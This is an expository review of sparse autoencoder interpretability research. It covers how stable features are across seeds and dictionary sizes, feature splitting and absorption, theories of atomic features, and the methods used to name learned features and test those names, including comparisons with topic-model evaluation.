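Anyone who wants to edit a model needs to know whether a feature and its match have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed one feature, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed's SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

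Of the matched pairs, 12 percent passed at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 percent at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70 percent at a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

Every pair that passed in these three settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. At the middle layer of DINOv2, only 304 of 512 such pairs passed. Li's fitted rule for predicting a pass required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Cosines above the usual 0.7 threshold are good evidence that two features are related, but the features may not be interchangeable.

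Li found a better shortcut by comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer itself. This comparison accounts for when and how strongly the features are active, as well as their directions. It mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosine rule.

Another of Li's tests bears on the subspace explanation, in which two SAEs describe the same space with different axes. If that is right, a combination of features from one SAE might replace a missing feature from the other. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature. In each setting, at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs then passed. Even if the SAEs shared a subspace, edits almost never carried over from one to the other. One reason could be that a weighted sum can rotate directions but can't change when each feature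 is active. Li's SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, though, and the result may differ for language models.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a different sparsity rule. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
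|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The older L1 penalty almost eliminates unstable features but makes reconstruction worse. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK. But in *Position*, which urges researchers to measure consistency routinely, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report that TopK was more consistent than L1 in their tests and can reach an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

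When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the share of live features that passed the strict test on Pythia 70M rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also made about 90 percent of the dictionary inactive, leaving 1,699 live features out of 16,384 in one SAE. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 is about 600 features, and 2 percent of the full dictionary is about 330, so the number of reproducible features grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would give similar results, but they didn't train one.

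Archetypal SAEs require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of typical activations, and their inventors reported much better stability across runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute this to every run starting with the same decoder directions. When they gave ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M that same start, the runs ended an average distance of 0.11 apart, compared with 0.17 for archetypal SAEs (0 means identical directions). When the runs started from different directions, the distance after 50 million tokens, by a slightly looser measure, was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones. Stability that comes from a shared starting point is the "redundant stability" that Belford and colleagues warned about in topic models.

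Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in how researchers often measure similarity. If all activations share a large common component, directions built from them look alike whatever else they represent. The typical activations they used as starting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero after they subtracted the mean activation.

Gerasimov and colleagues reduce this instability by training several SAEs, pooling their features, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those that recur most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The main drawback is having to train the extra SAEs. The further training also made some of the chosen features less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

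In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) return to sparse coding, replacing the encoder with a separate search for each activation. They argue that an ordinary encoder's rough estimates of feature strengths push different runs towards different dictionaries. Averaged over two language models and two vision models, decoder directions matched between runs had a cosine of 0.84, and the strengths of matched features had a correlation of 0.78. These figures were 2 and 13 percent higher than the best rival's on each measure. On Pythia 160M, training took about eight to ten times as long per token as it did with TopK, and using the finished dictionary took about 20 times as long. Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

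They also tested whether runs that agree have found the right features, using artificial activations built from known features. Across methods and settings, the dictionaries that agreed most between runs also tended to be closest to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. That is more encouraging than the results for LDA, where repeated runs resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. But the artificial activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, and real activations may not be.

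## How the number of classes changes what they mean

The researcher usually decides how many classes a program may form, and that number changes what each class means. In Brown clustering, for example, the merges form a tree. Cutting the tree near the root gives a few broad classes, and cutting it near the leaves gives many narrow ones. Depending on the cut, the branch with "day", "week", "month" and "year" could be one class, be split into several, or be part of a larger one.

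The cuts are at least nested. Each narrow class lies wholly inside a broad one, so you can rebuild the broad class by pooling the narrow ones, or use several cuts at once. Topic models such as LDA don't guarantee this. The topics from a 300-topic run need not be subdivisions of those from a 50-topic run. A broad biology topic might be split across several narrower topics, some of which also include chemistry.

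A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could in principle represent both broad and narrow classes, because several features can be active on the same token. The word "cheddar" could activate one feature for food, one for cheese and one for cheddar. A larger dictionary could then add narrow features and keep the broad ones. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs behave like this, and the answer bears on whether their features are units of the language model or by-products of the dictionary size.

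### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE it became three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features for the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is always known. It reports two features for L in one of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, one active on tokens that start with "l" and the other on tokens that start with "L". This split does little harm, since the two features together still cover the letter.

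Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature already supplies the general information. For example, another Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. But it doesn't activate on the token "short", which activates a separate feature for "short" and its variants.

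Chanin and colleagues checked whether the "short" feature carried the missing information about the first letter. Its direction has only a small component along "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But on this token it activates about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it adds a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. Removing it had little effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

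The L1 penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the token "short" is their sum. Using both features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature in the direction of the sum takes only √2, or about 1.41. Under TopK, using the single feature also leaves room for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's entry for the general feature did not activate where the specific feature was present.

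They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average rates of up to about 0.35. That top rate would mean that for 35 percent of the tokens whose first letter a simple trained classifier identifies correctly, the SAE's first-letter features don't activate and another feature supplies the letter. A feature used to detect deception could miss cases in the same way.

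### Can a parent and child coexist?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. If every labrador is a dog, the dictionary can't have one feature for "dog" and another for "labrador". It can instead have a feature for each breed, which is called splitting, or features for some breeds and one for "any other dog", which is called absorption.

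Splitting also has no natural end in this theory. If two features are active on an input and the dictionary has unused entries, replacing the two with a new entry that points in the direction of that activation will lower the loss. With enough entries, the best dictionary gives each distinct direction in the data its own feature.

The result depends on the text as well as the penalty. Dorrell checked, in pairs, about 3,700 features of an SAE trained on English web pages. No pair broke the rule on similar text, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one feature marked French loan words in English text, but on French text it was active so widely that it included every place where a grammatical feature was active. Two features can therefore be separate classes in one corpus and parent and child in another.

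In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues changed the training goal to keep the broad features. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. The main experiment used five, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at all five sizes. If an early "starts with S" feature failed to activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would have no other feature to replace it.

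On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. It took about 50 percent longer to train, and its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variance instead of 72.

Nesting dictionaries of different sizes in a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is close to keeping several cuts of a Brown tree at once. The researcher still chooses the sizes, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

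### The case against a privileged set

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that no dictionary size gives the correct list of features. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of atomic units, meaning units that don't break down into smaller ones. It tests for completeness and atomicity.

For completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching:

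1. Compare a feature's direction with every direction in the smaller SAE.
2. If the highest cosine is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), add the feature to the smaller SAE. This usually improves the reconstruction, so the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked.
3. If the cosine is above the threshold, adding the feature usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the SAE now counts the same information twice. Swap it, along with any related features, for the similar ones in the smaller SAE.

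In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was clearly incomplete, but a correct list of features could still exist, and a larger SAE might contain it.

The swaps also showed that some features in the larger SAE looked like combinations of several features in the smaller one. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can represent a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature per input. The sparsity rule therefore favors the nine combinations, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

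Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each of 49,152 GPT-2 features with about four of them. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, so a feature in a large dictionary can be a combination of features from a small one.

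The breakdown is partial, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Some of the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein. The team studied two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume the opposite, that a model has a fixed list of M features, which they call atoms, and that every representation is a sum of at most K of them. They prove three theorems about what a dictionary would find under this assumption.

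By the first theorem, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K features on some inputs. Any dictionary with the same M and K must be identical to the original, except for the order of its entries.

In their example, someone looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for both, "sidewalktree", would save effort. But to mention a tree on its own, this person would have to combine "sidewalktree" with another new word, "nosidewalk". Learning "tree" and "sidewalk" instead would also take two words, and "tree" would be enough to describe a lone tree.

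The blue square example does not meet the theorem's assumptions, which is why its nine combinations can need fewer active features than six simple units. The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. In the example, no shape is both red and blue, and each color and shape is either present or absent. If blueness and squareness could each vary in strength, one fixed direction could not reproduce every mixture of the two. Real features probably meet the assumptions only in part. Many vary in strength, but most sets of 64 features picked at random would never occur together in a sensible passage.

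The second theorem, the recovery principle, is about dictionaries too small to hold every atom. If such a dictionary is close to the best possible for its size and allows the right number of active features, it contains the most common atoms in the training data. A larger dictionary keeps those and adds rarer ones. The theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes appear apart, since no method can separate two that always occur together.

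The guarantee is weak because it covers only atoms that are more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms outside the top m put together, where m is the dictionary size. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m. For 131,072 entries the square root is about 362, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the theorem guarantees.

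The third theorem extends recovery to parent and child concepts, such as "dog" and "labrador". It guarantees that the features are active on the right inputs, but their directions may differ from those of the atoms.

Dorrell's proof excludes such pairs, but the two results use different sparsity rules. An L1 penalty is smaller when one feature is active instead of two. Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active features, so absorbing the parent has no sparsity benefit if the cap allows both parent and child to be active. They also assume that a child's strength varies and can exceed its parent's. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, every strength was 1, so the child's feature could always supply exactly the right amount of the parent.

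Both theories describe dictionaries at or near the optimum, which training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on artificial data from a known dictionary of parent and child features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the whole dictionary or merged features in the way theory predicts.

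### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theorems. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. And a large enough SAE should contain both parents and children, even if the parents are missing from SAEs of intermediate size.

The tests used about 90 million texts and two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The TopK SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features.

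For the first prediction, they counted a feature as persistent if every larger SAE had a matching direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73 percent were persistent for the Gemini model and 69 percent for the Nemotron model. They also trained some of the Gemini SAEs again with a new seed, which helps to put the figures in context:

| Number of features | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
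|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 features, changing the dictionary size lost only slightly more features than changing the seed. At 512, about a third of the features reappeared with a new seed but were missing from at least one larger SAE, so size mattered more. The two results aren't fully comparable, because features from the 512-feature SAE had to appear in eight larger SAEs, and those from the 32,768-feature SAE in only two.

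The team compared SAEs with k-means, a clustering method that puts each text in exactly one cluster. As the number of k-means clusters grew, the clusters only became smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad features and added narrow ones. This supports the idea that allowing several features to be active at once can remove the trade-off in the Brown tree.

To test the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched across any two collections. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data varies most, the highest figure was 15 percent and the median was 1 percent. The full collection contained the other four, and this overlap may have raised the top of the range. Features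 that were common in both collections were much more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

Training data changes a large part of the dictionary but leaves a shared core. However, the seed could account for many of the mismatches, since the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the data.

The third prediction produced the most surprising result. The team looked for features that identify the first letter or first two letters of a word, the continent or country of a city, and the biological group of a species. At every level, from broad to narrow, average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some parents disappeared and returned on the way. This table shows the share of words on which the Gemini feature for "starts with a" was active:

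| Number of features | Active features per text | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the gap in the middle with "molecules", their term for features that combine several atoms. For example, a family might have the atoms "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the SAE has one entry for the family, it learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature covers the whole family. With three, it can learn all the atoms. In the SAE with 2,048 features, the direction for words in "ab" was indeed a mixture of the largest SAE's directions for "ab" and "a".

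But the number of active features rose along with the dictionary size. When the team also gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, so the parent's return is weaker evidence about dictionary size than it first appears.

This may also explain the combinations that Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active features per token, whether the dictionary had 768 entries or 49,152. If GPT-2 represents a token with more atoms than that, the molecule theory predicts features that bundle several atoms together, such as "Einstein".

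The largest Gemini SAE also contained 114,762 pairs of features that looked like parent and child, some of which formed a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. However, the team counted a pair if the parent was active on at least 70 percent of the texts that activated the child, so absorption could leave a parent inactive on up to 30 percent of those texts and the pair would still count.

The main limitation is that the tests used embeddings of whole texts, whereas SAE research on chatbots mostly studies activations at each token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

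### Curved families of features

Both cases so far treat a feature as a single direction. Some things that models represent, such as the months of the year, lie on a circle instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what happens when a larger dictionary represents such a curved family, or manifold.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points around a circle needed only four features to cover it, but adding more kept lowering the loss, with each feature active on a shorter arc. These gains could continue up to dozens of features for the circle, and up to thousands for some other shapes. An SAE might therefore use new features to divide a common curve more finely instead of learning rare features that it hasn't found yet.

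Their model of this has two rates. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a curved family with n entries is proportional to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found about three million features.

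Nobody knows whether real SAEs do this, because the true frequencies and the shapes of the curves are unknown. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and also report some evidence against it. When the points varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra entries early on. Variation in strength would thus limit both this problem and absorption. The model also assumes that each entry serves only one family and that the families occupy perpendicular spaces, which absorption violates.

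Peng and colleagues found that small sets of features could reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colors in their embeddings. This suggests another interpretation, that a curve might consist of ordinary features active in overlapping combinations.

### What would decide between the two cases

The decisive experiment would repeat the tests of parent and child features on a language model's activations at each token, varying the dictionary size and the number of active features separately. If the atomic theory is right, then at some number of active features, "starts with S" should be active on "short" and stay active as the dictionary grows. Features such as "Einstein" should also stop breaking down into the features of smaller SAEs. If the gaps and combinations keep growing with the dictionary at every sparsity level, Leask and colleagues are right that the choice of dictionary size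 determines the units.

Chanin and colleagues' results don't settle this. Absorption fell as the number of active features rose, which fits the atomic theory. But when many features were active, the first-letter features also activated on the wrong tokens. The first-letter features were most accurate with about 25 to 50 active features in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and even then a simple classifier trained on labelled examples did better. The largest of these SAEs had about 65,000 features, so the experiments would have missed a parent feature that returns only in a bigger dictionary.

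A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. If no SAE found stable parents and children, the language model might have no atoms, or training might have failed to find them, as it did in the 200 artificial cases. Running the same training recipe on artificial activations with known parents and children would show whether the recipe could have found them.

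## How people name learned classes and test the names

A program numbers its classes, and people name them, usually after reading the words or passages that score highest in each class. Almost any such list can suggest a plausible theme. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows the three strongest examples for one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature in Pythia 6.9B. The passages mention an Economic Development Transportation Fund, the Williamsburg Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation. A language model described the feature as "economic concepts, development, and business". But in all three passages the feature is active on the word "Development", so it could just as well stand for that word, or for the names of public agencies. Choosing between these names would require checking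 whether the feature is active on other text, such as an article on inflation or a manual on developing photographs.

People can make three separate claims when they name a learned class, and a class can pass the test for one and fail the others. The first is that the class is nameable, meaning that people can see what its members have in common. The second is that the name is predictive, meaning that people can use it to predict which new words or passages belong to the class. The third is that the model uses the class, so that changing the class changes the output in the way the name suggests.

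### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test of whether topics are nameable, which they called word intrusion:

1. Take the five most probable words of a topic.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out just by being rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

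In one test, people look for the intruder, a word from outside the topic that has been mixed in with the topic's own words. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when the list is "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

A companion task, topic intrusion, tests whether a document's topics suit it. People saw the title and opening of a document with four topics, each represented by eight words, and had to find the intruder. Three were the document's most probable topics, and the intruder was an improbable one. The right answer scored 0, and a wrong answer scored lower the more probable the chosen topic was under the model. If the intruder had a probability of 0.05 in the document, choosing a topic with a probability of 0.15 scored log(0.05 / 0.15) = −1.1, and choosing one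 with a probability of 0.5 scored −2.3.

The team applied both tasks to LDA and two related models. The pLSI model has no prior on a document's mixture of topics, and the correlated topic model allows for topics that tend to appear together. The team fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task.

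Workers easily found the intruder added to "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". For "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but its topics did worst with the workers, while LDA's usually did best at word intrusion. Adding topics also improved prediction, and, surprisingly, better prediction went with lower word-intrusion scores across the models.

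Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlated model may have had a harder test, because its intruders could come from closely related topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that comparing models reliably takes at least 15 workers per task, and the experiment used eight. Even so, the experiment removed the grounds for assuming that a model with better predictions has clearer classes.

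### Coherence scores

Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would agree with them. The usual choice, normalized PMI, measures how strongly a topic's leading words go together in a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia. For each pair of words it is

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = PMI(w₁, w₂) / (−log P(w₁, w₂))

The value is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that always occur together. Early studies found that it agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of LDA and similar models.

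Developers then stopped having people evaluate their topic models. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and found that none had tested the claim on people. The team therefore compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. One of the neural models, D-VAE, scored clearly higher than the others on NPMI. With human workers, D-VAE did better at word intrusion, but LDA did better when they rated topics on a three-point scale.

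The team tested how often NPMI is misleading by drawing many pairs of random sets of topics and treating each set as the output of a different model. Depending on the corpus and the task, 31 to 48 percent of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in the workers' judgements. The best alternative formula was still wrong about a fifth of the time.

One reason is that NPMI favors obscure topics. D-VAE's topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.46, higher than any LDA topic from the same corpus, because such words rarely appear without one another. Workers said they knew the words in LDA topics over 90 percent of the time, but those in D-VAE topics only 70 percent of the time. The score may also be partly circular, because word embeddings roughly factorize a table of PMI values. A topic model built on embeddings could therefore get a good NPMI score without describing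 the documents any better.

Workers can also miss a real class. Only 23 percent found the intruder in a topic that began "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year", though the topic corresponds to the newspaper's real estate listings. Someone who knew the corpus would probably have named it at once. Word intrusion therefore measures whether people unfamiliar with the corpus can name a class, and a low score doesn't show that the program made a mistake.

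### A language model as namer and examiner

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, far too many for people to name, so researchers give the job to a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model (here GPT-4o mini) for a short description of what they share.
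3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give the description to a separate copy of the language model and ask it which passages activate the feature.
5. Score the description by the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

In a variant called fuzzing, the second model sees highlighted words and judges whether the feature is active on them. In simulation, an older variant that takes more compute, it predicts the feature's strength word by word. The scores are now a standard way to compare designs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports 0.87 for the neurons of a transformer built to have few neurons active at once, compared with 0.61 for those of an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well.

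These scores measure how well a name predicts when a feature is active, but the task is easier than in practice because half of the test passages activate the feature. Suppose predictions based on a description are right for 90 percent of active passages and 90 percent of inactive ones, and the feature is active in one passage out of 1,000. In 100,000 ordinary passages, 90 of the 100 active passages would be labeled active, but so would 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the passages labeled active would activate the feature.

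A low score can mean that the feature is obscure or that the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by returning to the intruder test, which needs no description. The test mixes four short passages that activate a feature with one that doesn't. They took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and found the intruder 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. A third of the features scored over 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85, so a language model seems to be a fair substitute for people on this test.

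The test also shows that a name based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit its weak ones. Accuracy was 78 percent on the passages where features were most active and lower where they were weakly active. In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51 percent of the time. It could only have guessed if features marked just the presence or absence of something.

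A much harder test is to replace the features' real strengths with strengths predicted from their descriptions, and see whether the language model still works. Paulo and Belrose report that an earlier attempt at this mostly failed.

### Names for a network that has learned nothing

A predictive name might still describe something the model did not learn in training. To check, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

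In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance only in a further control that replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

In random copies of Pythia 6.9B, one feature responds to the word "small", and its description mentions size. Another responds to "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. A third responds to "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Llama described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or things "possessing or having authority over something". A better language model would probably have noticed the shared word, but that would raise the random network's score.

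A random network still turns each word into a distinctive pattern and passes traces of it from layer to layer, so an SAE can learn to recognize the word. If a feature recognizes "small", then "the word 'small'" is a correct and predictive name for it. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might describe a random network faithfully in this way. Their control therefore shows only that a high average score is not enough to conclude that the SAE has found concepts the model learned.

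Heap and colleagues note that the control doesn't show that features from trained models are equally meaningless. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features in the random copies mostly still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Bricken and colleagues had also found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Stability across seeds can reveal a difference that average description scores miss, as it did in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2.

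Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Descriptions of that version's features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

That result is less damning than it looks, because the rule still left room for learning. A direction can satisfy the rule and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, and the encoder was free to learn. When the team fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained only 58 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary SAE.

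Korznikov and colleagues found that even in an SAE with fixed random directions, the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment or language identified it 70 percent of the time, the same as in an ordinary SAE. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Finding a feature that fits a concept is weak evidence unless you also know how well the best random feature would fit. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

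Better measures may help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran similar checks on features from an image model. One existing score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained SAE or random activations, but scores that matched features to labelled concepts did distinguish them.

### Taking a feature away

To find out whether a model uses a class, researchers have to change that class inside the model. One test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Success doesn't show that any one feature is a unit the model uses, because the edit can change many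 features at once and a combination of random directions can carry much of the same information.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that each correspond to a single word and its variants, because the right name for such a feature is hardly in doubt. They removed one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the activation wherever the feature was active. They then measured the change in the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability for the next token, and compared it with the effect of removing random features of similar strength.

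In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of SAE, the word's logit fell significantly further than in the comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features from late layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them from early ones. Early removals mostly disturbed the layers that followed.

These results are better evidence that a model uses a feature than any description score, but "necessary" is a strong word for effects of this size. The word's logit fell by an average of 0.52 for features that stand for numbers and only 0.063 for ordinary nouns. If the other tokens' logits stay the same, those falls cut the odds of the word by about 41 percent and 6 percent. Only 13 percent of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

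Part of the effect may also be automatic. The team selected features whose directions resembled the word's own embedding, and removing such a direction could lower the word's score regardless of how the model uses it. The effect remained significant in eight of nine tests when they compared these features with others equally close to an embedding. But the tests measured only whether the same word was likely to come next, and a model might use a feature for "dog" mainly to predict "barked".

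The effect also varied with the SAE. After a removal, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word stayed near its old place in the model's ranking of possible tokens. It did for 96 to 98 percent of features from LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, but for only 62 to 71 percent of those from Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. They suspect the gap comes from differences in how the SAEs were trained, but the LlamaScope features came from Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the language models could also be responsible. Two types of SAE compared on the same Gemma models also differed, which the choice of language model can't explain.

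### Against simpler tools

If a feature is correctly named and the model uses it, the feature should be good for detecting or steering what its name describes. The natural baselines are a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and prompting the model directly for the desired result.

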